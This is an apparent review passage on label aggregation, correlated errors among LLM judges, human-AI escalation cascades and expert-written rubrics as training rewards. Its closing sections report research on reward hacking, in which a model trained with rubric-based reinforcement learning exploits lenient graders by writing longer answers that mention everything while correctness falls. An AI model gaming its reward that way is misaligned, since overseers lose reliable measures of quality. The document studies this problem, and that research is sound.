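Dawid and Skene's full model gives each source a *confusion matrix*, a table of how often it assigns each label to outputs of each true class. With more than two classes, the model can mismatch names and classes in many ways. It can also reach a poor solution from a poor starting guess. *Spectral Methods meet EM* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2014) reduces that risk by calculating the starting point from patterns of agreement among three groups of workers.

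These tables need a lot of data because, on a five-point scale, each source has 20 separate probabilities to estimate. The model in *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) uses only five numbers per source, one for its reliability and four for its cutoffs between ratings. Ahn proves that Dawid and Skene's model needs several times as many items to reach the same accuracy, even when both models' assumptions hold.

### Rules written by people and by language models

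In 2016 researchers proposed *data programming*, in which experts write rules called labeling functions instead of judging outputs one at a time. Snorkel, a 2017 system, made the approach popular. *Structured Exploration and Exploitation of Label Functions for Automated Data Annotation* (Lam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rule that labels a review positive if it contains "excellent" and negative if it contains "terrible", and otherwise abstains. Snorkel estimates the rules' accuracies and correlations and combines their votes into labels for training an ordinary classifier. An expert can then label thousands of outputs with an hour's work, if they can express the judgment as a rule.

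Language models can now write the rules or vote themselves. In EXPONA, a system by Lam and colleagues, GPT-4.1 writes keyword rules, and small classifiers trained on a few labeled examples also vote when they are confident enough. The system discards the rules and classifiers that do badly on the labeled examples and combines the votes of the rest.

EXPONA labeled almost all the data in 11 text-classification datasets and produced better labels than three earlier automated systems. But the final classifier scored a median of only about two points out of 100 higher than one trained on just the labeled examples, which numbered between 18 and 1,800 per dataset. The largest gains were 16 points on YouTube comments, with 18 labeled examples, and 11 points on financial comments, with 87.

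The statistical model didn't always improve on simple majority voting. In a comparison on three datasets, majority voting gave the best or joint-best labels on two, and Dawid and Skene's method did best on the third. Keyword rules also miss what a text only implies. Rules from two earlier systems couldn't label a complaint about a closed shop because it contained no obviously negative words. Many flaws in research plans would be similarly hard to catch with keyword rules, because the problem is often something the plan leaves out.

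### Learning whom to trust during fine-tuning

A developer can also estimate the annotators' reliability while training the language model. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, treat each label as a mixture of the model's own prediction and a random guess. Suppose that annotator i has expertise β_i, between 0 and 1, that there are K possible labels, and that the model itself gives label y a probability of m(y). The chance that the annotator chooses y is then

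$$(1 - \beta_i) \cdot \frac{1}{K} + \beta_i \cdot m(y)$$

Training adjusts the model and every β_i together. When β_i is close to zero, the label is treated as a random guess that doesn't depend on the model's prediction, so it hardly changes the model. Like Khetan and colleagues' method, this one works even with one label per item.

On Wikipedia comments that crowd workers had labeled as personal attacks or not, a 250-million-parameter model reached 92.4% accuracy with one label per comment, compared with 84.7% for ordinary fine-tuning. With all the labels, it reached 93.5%. Combining the labels beforehand gave 91.6% with Dawid and Skene's method and 84.9% with majority voting.

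This was the most favorable case, and the researchers had deliberately kept only the most and least accurate workers. On a dataset labeled by trained raters of similar quality, the method made almost no difference. A panel of qualified specialists may be more like those trained raters. The expertise estimates were also unreliable on a simulated task with two possible answers, where an annotator who was right 90% of the time got a score of only 0.28.

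### When the sources share their mistakes

All of these weights can be badly wrong if the sources make the same mistakes. The *Kish formula*, from survey statistics, estimates how many independent votes k sources are worth when their errors have an average correlation of φ:

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k - 1)\,\varphi}$$

Suppose five models are each right on 80% of plans, but on 90% of plans they all copy the same judgment. Their errors then have a correlation of 0.9, and their five votes are equivalent to 1.09 independent votes. The table compares them with five independent models of the same accuracy.

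| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote is right | 94% | 81% |
| All five agree | 33% | 93% |
| Unanimous verdict is wrong | 0.1% | 19% |

A developer without expert labels sees only the middle row, and could easily take 93% agreement as a sign of high accuracy. Dawid and Skene's method also treats agreement as evidence of accuracy. Each model agrees with the majority on 98% of plans, so the method estimates each model's accuracy at about 98%. It puts the chance that a unanimous verdict is wrong at about one in 400 million, when the true chance is nearly one in five. An independent reviewer who is right 95% of the time would agree with this majority on only 78% of plans, so the method would give that reviewer less weight than any of the five models.

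Real language models are less alike than this, but their errors still overlap a lot. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers classify how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority answers of 100 people. The average error correlation was 0.39, so the nine votes were worth 2.18 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only about 2.6.

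The panel of nine was right 72.0% of the time, barely more often than its best member, at 71.8%. Nine independent judges would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine members agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with the 0.02% expected if their errors were independent. Dawid and Skene's method lowered the panel's accuracy to 70.7%. Some of the sentence pairs were ambiguous, which could make the models look worse than they were. But even on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine votes were worth only 2.7 independent ones.

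In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) also found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies, so better models won't necessarily make better panels. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions.

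Correlations between pairs can also understate how often a whole panel fails together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models on 330 math problems, and all of them failed on 17 (5.2%), compared with the roughly 2.3% predicted from pairwise correlations. No method of choosing among the models' answers could have scored above 94.8%. The estimate is rough because there were so few problems, and some of the 17 may reflect faulty answer keys.

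Choosing models from different families helps less than one might hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate how often two models accept the same false claim. If they wrongly accept false claims at rates p_1 and p_2, and their errors have correlation ρ, the rate is

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho \sqrt{p_1 (1 - p_1)\, p_2 (1 - p_2)}$$

In their experiments, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 with one method of reading the models' internal activations. For two models that each accept 30% of false claims, that change would reduce shared errors from 16.6% to 14.5%. Replacing one of them with a model that accepts only 20% would reduce shared errors to 12.6%, even if the correlation stayed at 0.36. Mixing families reduced measured shared errors by less, from 9.8% to 8.9%, and slightly increased them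 with another method of reading the activations.

A developer can find some shared errors without labels by asking models about opposite claims. A model that accepts both "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72" must be wrong about one of them, and if two models accept both claims, they share an error. But if both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, each model's answers are consistent and the check misses the error.

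### What a few expert labels add

A single expert label can give strong evidence about which of the two mirror-image solutions is true. In the example with sources A, B and C, a unanimous verdict is right 97% of the time under the true solution and 3% of the time under its mirror image. If an expert checks one unanimous plan and agrees with the verdict, that favors the true solution by about 31 to 1.

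Expert labels can also expose errors that the cheap sources share, but only if experts label some outputs on which those sources agree. Auditing 30 random plans on which the five models above all agree would take 15 hours and would almost certainly find at least one error, with about six expected. At the 9.1% error rate that Kohli measured, the chance of finding at least one would be 94%.

Finally, expert labels help calibrate the combined probabilities. In *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, Li (2026) argues for keeping weak judges once labels are available, because a judge who is right 30% of the time provides as much information as one who is right 70% of the time. On one benchmark, 104 judges calibrated with 75 labels predicted the answers as well as the five most accurate judges did with more than 300 labels. The size of this reduction in labels is doubtful, because the calibrated panel typically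 gave the right answer a probability of about 99%, which is hard to reconcile with its 93.6% accuracy before calibration.

Better weights can't add information that none of the sources contains. When Kohli used known answers to weight the nine judges by accuracy, the panel improved only from 72.0% to 72.2%. Labels from one subject also may not help much in another. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector on labeled claims to find false claims that two models had accepted. When comparing a false claim with a true one, it ranked the false one as more suspicious 82% of the time on familiar kinds of data, but only about 65% of the time on new datasets.

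## Passing cases from automated judges to people

A developer that can estimate how likely a cheap verdict is to be right can keep the verdicts that are likely to be right and pay for a better judgment of the rest. *Escalation* means passing a case from a cheaper judge to a more expensive one, and a series of judges that works this way is a *cascade*. In a typical cascade, a model judges every output, crowd workers judge the cases where the model's verdict is doubtful, and experts judge the cases that are still doubtful after that.

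### What a cascade costs and what it misses

Suppose N outputs enter the cascade. The three judges charge c₁, c₂ and c₃ per case, and the first two escalate shares e₁ and e₂ of the cases they see. The total cost is

$$C = N\,(c_1 + e_1 c_2 + e_1 e_2 c_3)$$

The table applies this to 100,000 research plans, with prices of $0.01, $1 and $50 and 10% escalated at each stage. The error rates are invented.

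| Judge | Cases judged | Cost | Verdicts kept | Share wrong | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 100,000 | $1,000 | 90,000 | 3% | 2,700 |
| Crowd workers | 10,000 | $10,000 | 9,000 | 10% | 900 |
| Experts | 1,000 | $50,000 | 1,000 | 5% | 50 |
| Total | | $61,000 | 100,000 | 3.65% | 3,650 |

Having experts judge everything would cost $5 million. Escalating only some cases to them saves most of that, but almost three quarters of the remaining errors are confident wrong verdicts that no person reviews. Hiring better experts could remove at most 50 errors. Doubling the share of cases that the model escalates would raise the cost to $121,000 and would help only with errors about which the model was slightly less confident, so a wrong verdict that it was 99% sure of would remain.

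### When to pass a case on

Let p be the chance that the current judge is wrong about a case, p′ the chance that the next judge would be wrong about it, c the next judge's price and L the cost of a wrong verdict. Keeping the verdict costs pL on average, and passing the case on costs c + p′L. The developer should therefore escalate when

$$pL > c + p'L, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad p - p' > \frac{c}{L}$$

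Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) prove in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* that this rule is optimal for a cascade of two classifiers. With more stages, p′L has to include the cost of any later escalation.

If a wrong verdict costs $500, a crowd worker who is paid $1 per case and is wrong 10% of the time has an expected cost of $51. The model should therefore send a crowd worker any case where its own chance of error is above 10.2% ($51 / $500). An expert who is paid $50 per case and is wrong 5% of the time has an expected cost of $75, so a crowd worker's verdict should go to an expert if its chance of error is above 15%.

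If a wrong verdict costs only $100, that second threshold rises to 55%, and the expert is never worth the money, because a yes-or-no verdict that is more likely wrong than right can be reversed instead. At $5,000 per error, the threshold is 6%. However costly errors are, it can never fall below 5%, the expert's own error rate.

### Why confidence alone is not enough

The rule depends on both judges, but many cascades use only the first judge's confidence. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that this works well if the next judge is equally accurate on every case. More generally, it works if the next judge would improve most on the cases where the first is least confident, and progressively less as the first judge's confidence rises. It can fail badly when the next judge is a specialist who is good at some cases and poor at others. It also wastes money on cases with labels so noisy that nobody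 could do better than chance, and it can go wrong when new cases differ from the ones used to calibrate the confidence.

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) proposed *learning to defer*, which trains a model together with the rule for routing cases to a person, taking that person's strengths and weaknesses into account. Routing by the model's confidence is the special case in which the person does equally well on everything. The paper gives the example of a model that screens for melanoma and is poor at recognizing the non-pigmented kind. A confidence rule would send those patients to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at recognizing it, the model should decide despite its uncertainty.

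Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, do this by giving the classifier one extra answer, "defer". Let π_y be the probability that the classifier gives to the correct answer and π_d the probability that it gives to deferring. The training loss for one example is

$$-\ln \pi_y - \mathbf{1}[\text{expert is right}] \, \ln \pi_d$$

The classifier earns credit for deferring only on training examples the expert got right, so it has to learn the answers to the others itself. Mozannar and Sontag prove that the ideal solution defers exactly when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the classifier's best answer. For example, if those chances are 80% and 60%, the ideal solution gives "defer" a probability of 44% and the best answer 33%.

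Training the classifier and the deferral rule together matters most when the classifier can't learn everything. In one example, the classifier can only separate cases with a straight line, and the data contain two groups. No straight line can separate the cases in the larger group, but the expert judges them perfectly. A classifier trained on its own tries to fit both groups and probably succeeds with neither. One trained to defer leaves the larger group to the expert and fits the smaller one.

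Learning to defer requires training examples with both the person's answer and the correct one. For research plans, the expert's judgment is usually the closest thing to a correct answer, so the expert counts as right by definition. Confidence is therefore a reasonable guide for the final stage. Learning to defer is more useful one stage earlier, where expert labels can show which kinds of plans crowd workers misjudge.

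### When experts can't keep up

A fixed price per case assumes that an expert is always available. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) limits how many cases each expert can take per batch, such as a working day, because a workload that is manageable over a month can still be too much on a single day. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) addresses the situation where the developer must also learn who is good at judging which cases while assigning them.

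If the cases arrive together, the developer can rank them by p − p′ and escalate from the top until the hours run out. If they arrive one at a time, every escalated case also delays the ones behind it. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, add this delay to the price. Suppose that in each round the experts finish one case with probability μ, and that each waiting case costs h per round. If no further cases arrive, adding one to a queue of b raises the total waiting cost by

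$$\frac{h\,(b+1)}{\mu}$$

With h at $1 and μ at 50%, that is $2 when the queue is empty and $42 when 20 cases are waiting. In the example with $500 errors, the longer queue would raise the threshold for calling an expert from 15.4% to 23.4%, so the developer should accept more doubtful verdicts from the automated judge when the experts are busy. In a test on medical exam questions, accounting for the queue made no difference when the experts kept up with arrivals, but it was essential when they fell behind.

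### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

All of these rules need a believable estimate of p, and a language model's stated confidence is often too high. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, set the threshold from about 500 human labels instead:

1. A model judges the labeled cases, and the developer records its confidence in each verdict.
2. Starting with a very strict threshold, the developer counts how often the verdicts above it disagree with people and calculates an upper limit on the true rate of disagreement.
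3. The developer lowers the threshold step by step and stops before the limit exceeds the target.

Suppose the target is at most 10% disagreement with people, and we calculate an upper limit on the true disagreement rate that should hold 90% of the time. If 20 of 300 verdicts above a threshold disagree with people, the upper limit is about 9%, so the threshold is acceptable. If 7 of only 100 verdicts disagree, the upper limit is about 11.5%, so the threshold is not acceptable. The observed rate is almost the same in both cases, but 100 verdicts are too few to show that the true rate meets the target.

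The guarantee works with almost any measure of confidence, but a better measure lets the model judge more cases itself. Jung, Brahman and Choi prompted the model up to five times, each time with example judgments from a different annotator, and averaged the results. For GPT-4, this cut the calibration error at least in half. Their cascade started with a small model, passed doubtful cases to two stronger models in turn, and left a case unjudged if none of the three was confident enough.

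On pairs of summaries with a 90% target, the cascade judged 56% of cases and met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data. GPT-4 never met the target when it judged every case. On chatbot answers with an 80% target, a version of the cascade judged 78% of cases at about a fifth of the cost of using GPT-4. These models are long out of date, but the statistical procedure works the same way with newer ones.

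The cases the models didn't judge would go to people, but people also disagreed more about them. On average, 81.5% chose the majority answer on these cases, compared with 90.2% on the cases the models judged. Some of the cases that reach an expert are therefore ambiguous, and one more opinion won't settle them.

The guarantee also holds only on average. If a judge keeps 90,000 verdicts under a 10% target, 9,000 of them can disagree with people without breaking the guarantee. The guarantee assumes that new cases resemble the calibration set. A judge calibrated on answers from some chatbots and tested on answers from others still met the target more than 90% of the time, but none of those chatbots had been trained against it.

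### A cascade for 1.3 million labels

In *MYTHTRIAGE*, Jung, Mittal and colleagues (2025) used a cascade to check each of 164,000 YouTube videos for eight myths about opioid addiction, such as the claim that medication only replaces one drug with another. Six clinical researchers labeled 310 videos as a test set. GPT-4o labeled another 1,466 to train a small classifier for each myth, and these classifiers handled the routine cases.

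The cascade escalated a case to GPT-4o if the classifier's confidence was low. It also escalated every verdict of a type the classifier had often got wrong in validation, such as "supports the myth", regardless of confidence. This second rule improved accuracy more than the confidence threshold did, and the two together worked best.

| Method | Estimated hours | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Experts label everything | 8,209 | $59,500 |
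| GPT-4o labels everything | 1,240 | $21,800 |
| Cascade | 300 | $1,282 |

The estimate of expert cost is far too low because it is based on the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour. The cascade in the comparison also didn't include experts, since its second judge was a model and people only supplied the test labels.

The classifiers escalated 5.4% of the 1.3 million labels, but on the clinicians' test set they had escalated between 5% and 67%, depending on the myth. Most of the recommended videos had nothing to do with the myths and were presumably easy to label. A developer whose outputs are all difficult research plans shouldn't expect such a low rate. The cascade's accuracy also varied by myth. On a scale from 0 to 1 that gives each type of verdict equal weight, it scored 0.68 for the hardest myth and 0.86 for the two easiest, compared with 0.82 to 0.87 for GPT-4o alone.

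### Combining human and AI raters

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind had an AI rater with a search engine check 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers for factual accuracy. The rater judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of judgments that matched the most common one. When confidence was 62% or lower, the sentence went to several people recruited online, who decided by majority vote.

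The AI rater was right on 87.7% of all sentences and people on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences the AI rater escalated, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI rater only 60.5%, so using people's ratings for those sentences and the AI rater's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. When people could see the web evidence the AI rater had collected, they were right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, and overall accuracy rose to 91.3%.

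These figures also show that the confidence threshold missed more than half of the AI rater's errors. Of about 236 errors, about 125 were on sentences that the rater didn't escalate. Even if human reviewers had judged every escalated sentence correctly, the total would have risen to only 93.5%.

Two studies from 2026 found much smaller benefits. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026) tested GPT-5-mini and lay raters on reading, reasoning, factual questions and detecting deception. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ et al., 2026) collected judgments from 416 lay raters on tasks such as spotting unsafe plans by AI agents. "Perfect routing" in the table is the accuracy of a rule that picks a correct judge whenever there is one.

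| Study | People alone | AI alone | Routing by confidence or similar signals | Perfect routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | 80.6% | 87.7% | 89.3% | – |
| Xu and colleagues | 49.9% | 68.9% | 69.3% | About 78% |
| Shi and colleagues | 62.5% | 65.3% | On average 0.3 points below the better judge | 78.0% |

In the study by Shi and colleagues, people were right on 12.7% of the items when the AI model was wrong, so their judgments could add a lot, but it was hard to know when to use them. The average of −0.3 points across 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and judges is optimistic, because it uses whichever routing rule did best on the test data. In the study by Xu and colleagues, the model's confidence on the deception tasks was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

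Jain and colleagues credit their success to well-calibrated confidence and to people losing less accuracy than the AI rater on the sentences it found hard. Both conditions may be easier to meet in fact-checking than in detecting deception. None of these studies used experts, who might add more, especially on technical questions.

### How pipelines break

Thresholds become outdated as the model being judged changes. Suppose the model learns to write plans with a flaw that the first judge doesn't recognize, and the share of the judge's confident verdicts that are wrong rises from 3% to 10%. In the opening example, the number of errors that nobody reviews would rise from 2,700 to 9,000, while the cost and the escalation rate could stay the same. Reinforcement learning makes this more likely if the first judge also provides the reward.

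Human raters' accuracy can also change. In a later round of Jain and colleagues' experiments, more practiced raters were right 82.7% of the time without help, up from 75.1%. Seeing the evidence no longer improved their judgments of the escalated sentences, and seeing the AI rater's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made those judgments worse.

An earlier verdict can sway a reviewer even when it is wrong. In the original round, people who saw the AI rater's verdict and reasoning did significantly worse on the sentences it had got wrong than people who saw nothing, while those who saw only search results and quotations did not. Shi and colleagues showed raters a model's three most likely answers in random order, without its confidence. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but on questions the model got wrong, these raters were 20.6% accurate, compared with 36.7% for unassisted raters. The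 comparison wasn't randomized, but the pattern is worrying because a reviewer in a cascade is there to catch the earlier judge's mistakes. A developer can show reviewers only the evidence, or record their own judgment before revealing the verdict.

Experts in a cascade also see only hard cases. None of these studies measured how this affects their judgment, but someone who reads only borderline plans could plausibly forget what an ordinary one looks like. Seeing only hard cases probably also slows experts down. Jain and colleagues' raters judged about 25 sentences an hour when they saw the whole set and about 14 when they saw only those with low AI confidence, although most of the second group also had extra material to read. The same slowdown among experts would raise the $50,000 in the opening example to almost $90,000.

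### Checking the cases that nobody escalated

Saketos and colleagues point out that a cascade can't correct its own overconfidence, because experts label only the cases it escalates. Their algorithm initially assumes that the model is always wrong and escalates cases until labels show otherwise, as far as the queue allows. This helps at the beginning, but their analysis assumes that the model's accuracy at each confidence level stays fixed.

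When the first judge's accuracy can change, the developer also needs random checks on the cases it kept. In the opening example, expert checks on 300 of the 90,000 would cost $15,000 and raise the total to $76,000. The experts would find about nine errors if the error rate were 3%, and about 30 if it were 10%. An alarm set to go off at 18 or more errors would be wrong less than 1% of the time at either rate.

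The developer can mix these cases into the experts' queue without marking them. Experts then see some ordinary plans, so they can't assume a plan is doubtful just because it reached them. The new labels also help recalibrate the threshold or retrain the first judge.

The checks have to be repeated whenever the model changes substantially. If the 100,000 plans came from ten successive versions of a model, 300 checks on each version would cost $150,000, more than twice as much as the cascade itself.

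## Rubrics and principles written by experts

An expert at the end of a cascade settles one case at a time. If the expert instead writes down what makes a research plan good, a model can apply those criteria to any number of plans. The expert no longer reads the plans, so the grades depend on how well the criteria cover what matters and how accurately the model applies them.

### From criteria to a reward

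Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and scientific questions. In one version of their method:

1. Each prompt has its own list of criteria. A criterion has a weight of 1.0 if it is essential, 0.7 if it is important, 0.3 if it is optional and 0.9 if it describes a mistake to avoid.
2. The model in training writes 16 responses to the prompt.
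3. A grader model decides whether each response meets each criterion.
4. The reward is the total weight of the criteria the response meets, divided by the total weight of all the criteria.
5. GRPO makes responses with above-average rewards more likely.

If w_j is the weight of criterion j, and c_j is 1 when the response meets it and 0 otherwise, the reward is

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

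The table applies this to four invented plans for testing whether fine-tuning makes a model less honest.

| Criterion | Weight | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Plan D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compares the fine-tuned model with the original | 1.0 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Justifies the sample size | 0.7 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Lists the software needed | 0.3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Avoids testing on the training prompts | 0.9 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
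| Reward | | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.10 |

Plan C has nothing to compare the fine-tuned model with, so its results would mean little. It still scores slightly above the average reward of 0.63, because several minor merits can make up for a fatal flaw in a weighted sum, and training therefore makes it more likely.

The developer could instead require a plan to meet every criterion, in which case only plan A would pass. But small grading errors then add up. Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, point out that if ten checks each wrongly fail 5% of correct outputs, only about 60% of correct outputs pass all ten. Gunjal and colleagues got their best results overall by showing the grader the whole rubric and asking for a single grade from 1 to 10. This avoids choosing numerical weights but makes it harder to see why a response got its grade.

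### Principles, domain rubrics and prompt rubrics

The broadest criteria are general principles. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained an Anthropic assistant to be harmless using about ten principles and no human labels of harmfulness. At the time, training on human feedback typically took tens of thousands of labels. The model first used randomly drawn principles to criticize and rewrite its own answers to harmful requests, and learned from the rewritten answers. A model then used the principles to choose the better of two answers, and these choices helped train a reward model.

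Crowd workers preferred the resulting assistant to ones trained on human labels of harmfulness. But people still labeled helpfulness and judged the final result, so the method saved only some of the human labeling. It also relied on the model already being able to recognize harm. Similarly, a principle such as "Choose the plan with the better design" is of little use to a grader that can't recognize a good design.

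A domain rubric is a single list of criteria for all prompts of one kind, such as all research plans. It might take experts a few days to write, and it covers prompts that nobody has written yet. But it can't include anything specific to one prompt. Gunjal and colleagues found that models trained with a generic list performed worse than models trained with prompt-specific rubrics.

A prompt rubric can include the answer. One of their medical rubrics requires the response to recommend about 150 milliequivalents of sodium bicarbonate over the first four hours. A grader with little medical knowledge can check that, but the criterion is useless for most other patients. Being specific also doesn't guarantee a good rubric. When Ye and Benton had a model use two to six expert critiques to write a separate rubric for each task, the rubrics barely improved the stories and didn't improve the research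 plans.

### What experts have written

The best-known collection of prompt rubrics is HealthBench, a medical benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain*, a 2025 survey, reports that 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop HealthBench's 5,000 conversations. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), which covers research reports, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues had one expert write each prompt and its rubric, a second review them and a third make final changes. The experts had strong backgrounds in science or technology but weren't necessarily specialists in the prompt's subject. *LexRubric* (2026) also used three experts per question, all in law. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), Shah, Hines and colleagues had clinicians write rubrics for grading AI-written medical notes.

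| Project | Experts | Prompts or cases | Criteria | Reported effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 262 physicians | 5,000 | 48,562 | – |
| Sharma and colleagues | Three per prompt | 101 | 2,593 | Over 2,800 hours |
| *LexRubric* | Three per question | 872 | – | About $154,000, including reference answers |
| Shah and colleagues | 20 clinicians | 823 | Median of 5 per rubric | 919 hours |

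Sharma and colleagues' project took about 28 hours of work per prompt, while the clinicians averaged 17.7 minutes for each rubric that passed a quality test. Before writing a rubric, the clinician picked the best and worst of several notes. A grader then used the rubric to score both notes three times, and the rubric passed only if the best note's lowest score was above the worst note's highest. Of the 5,797 rubrics, 3,060 passed. Experts can evidently recognize a good note without being able to write criteria that lead a model to the same judgment.

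### Gains from training on rubrics

Gunjal and colleagues compared several rewards by training on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and testing on another 1,000.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Grade from 1 to 10, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Grade from 1 to 10, compared with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
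| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |

The physicians' rubrics did no better than those a model wrote from reference answers. In *RubricBench*, by contrast, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that judges using rubrics they wrote themselves picked the better of two responses about 58% of the time, and that human-written rubrics raised accuracy by about 27 percentage points. Their benchmark deliberately includes pairs in which the worse response looks better, and the models had no reference answers. A reference answer may therefore give a model much of what it would otherwise need from an expert's rubric, but someone has to write or approve that answer.

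HealthBench scores answers with rubrics, so its scores can't show whether the answers improved in ways the criteria don't cover. In a separate experiment, training on science rubrics also raised multiple-choice accuracy by up to 7% (relative) compared with training on grades given without a rubric.

Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on about 900 tasks with expert-written rubrics, typically of about 19 criteria each. The share of criteria the model met on new tasks rose from 57.9% to 73.4%. Its scores also rose on two benchmarks designed by other researchers, from 28.2% to 36.6% and from 41.1% to 51.2%. This was a single training run by Surge AI, which sells expert-written data. The tasks were also unusually well suited to rubrics, since following detailed instructions largely consists of meeting a list of requirements.

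### When a rubric saves time

If a rubric takes W hours to write and saves s hours of expert review per output, it breaks even after

$$n = \frac{W}{s}$$

outputs. The next table applies this to 100,000 research plans that a model writes for 300 prompts, with half an hour saved per plan. The 20-hour and two-hour figures are assumptions. The others come from the clinicians' average and from the hours per prompt for *ResearchRubrics*.

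| Rubric | Writing time | Break-even point | Total writing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for all prompts | 20 hours | 40 plans in total | 20 hours |
| One per prompt, clinicians' average | 17.7 minutes | 1 plan per prompt | 89 hours |
| One per prompt, moderate care | 2 hours | 4 plans per prompt | 600 hours |
| One per prompt, *ResearchRubrics* | 28 hours | 56 plans per prompt | 8,300 hours |

If the model writes over 300 plans per prompt, reading them all would take 50,000 hours, and every option saves a lot of time. If it wrote only 16, reading them would take eight hours per prompt, and the 28-hour rubric would take longer than reading the plans.

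Shah and colleagues reused their rubrics on seven versions of a note-writing system, with ten notes per case from each version. The 919 hours come to just under a minute per note, even with two rubrics per case. The project therefore saved time if a clinician would have needed more than a minute to judge each note, which seems likely.

The calculation treats the rubric's grade as equal to the expert's judgment. Having experts also check 2% of the research plans would add 1,000 hours, more than it would take to write a rubric for every prompt at two hours each.

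### Whether rubrics can replace expert labels

Model graders don't always apply criteria as experts would. Sharma and colleagues compared three models' verdicts with those of nine experts on 303 research reports. They measured agreement with macro F1, which gives each type of verdict equal weight and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. The scores were 0.72 to 0.76, slightly above the 0.71 reported for HealthBench. When graders could also answer "partially satisfied", the scores fell to between 0.53 and 0.57.

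A stronger grader may make little difference if the criteria leave nothing to interpret. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), which tested graders on exams, the choice of grader explained only 0.2% of the variation in scores. Grading errors matter more in training, because the model learns whatever the grader wrongly accepts.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured this by having three stronger models check the training grader's verdicts. On medical questions, a weak grader agreed with the majority of the three on 83% of criteria before training. Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria the weak grader had newly marked as met. The three models unanimously rejected 39% of these at first and 65% later. With a stronger training grader, the unanimous rejection rate stayed between 15% and 21%.

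The graders made three kinds of mistakes, in roughly equal shares. They accepted a response that met only part of a criterion, assumed it had said something it hadn't, or accepted something that was only related to what the criterion required. For example, a grader might accept "we will use a suitable control" when the criterion asks for a specific control and a reason for choosing it. Mehta and colleagues try to prevent such mistakes by editing a response so that the correct verdict changes, then checking that the grader's verdict changes too. Having experts review the grades a grader is unsure about can also help, but not when the grader is confidently wrong.

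#### Criteria that nobody wrote

Even a perfect grader can't penalize a flaw that the rubric omits. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiment with the stronger grader, the three reference models chose the trained model's answers in 85.8% of cases when they used the rubric. Without the rubric, they chose the original model's answers in 78.4% of cases. On a seven-point scale, completeness improved by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

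About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on criteria that rewarded an answer for including something, and under 9% was on avoiding errors or unwanted content. A model can earn most of that 90% by writing longer answers that mention everything. Listing what a good answer contains is easier than predicting all the ways an answer could go wrong.

Experts might have omitted less than the automated system that wrote those training rubrics, but 76% of the weight in HealthBench's physician-written criteria also rewards including something. Mahmoud and colleagues found the same disagreement between judges with and without rubrics on HealthBench. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), which covers medical consultations, reports that two judges without rubrics also preferred the untrained model, one in about two thirds of pairs and the other in nearly all. One answer from the trained model recommended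 emergency care only after two thousand characters, but it would get full credit under a criterion that checks only whether the recommendation appears.

The judges in both studies were models, and they may favor short answers more than a physician would. Mehta and colleagues inspected a sample of responses from before and after training and saw no systematic decline. Still, these results are strong evidence against relying on the rubric score alone, because it kept rising while other measures of quality fell.

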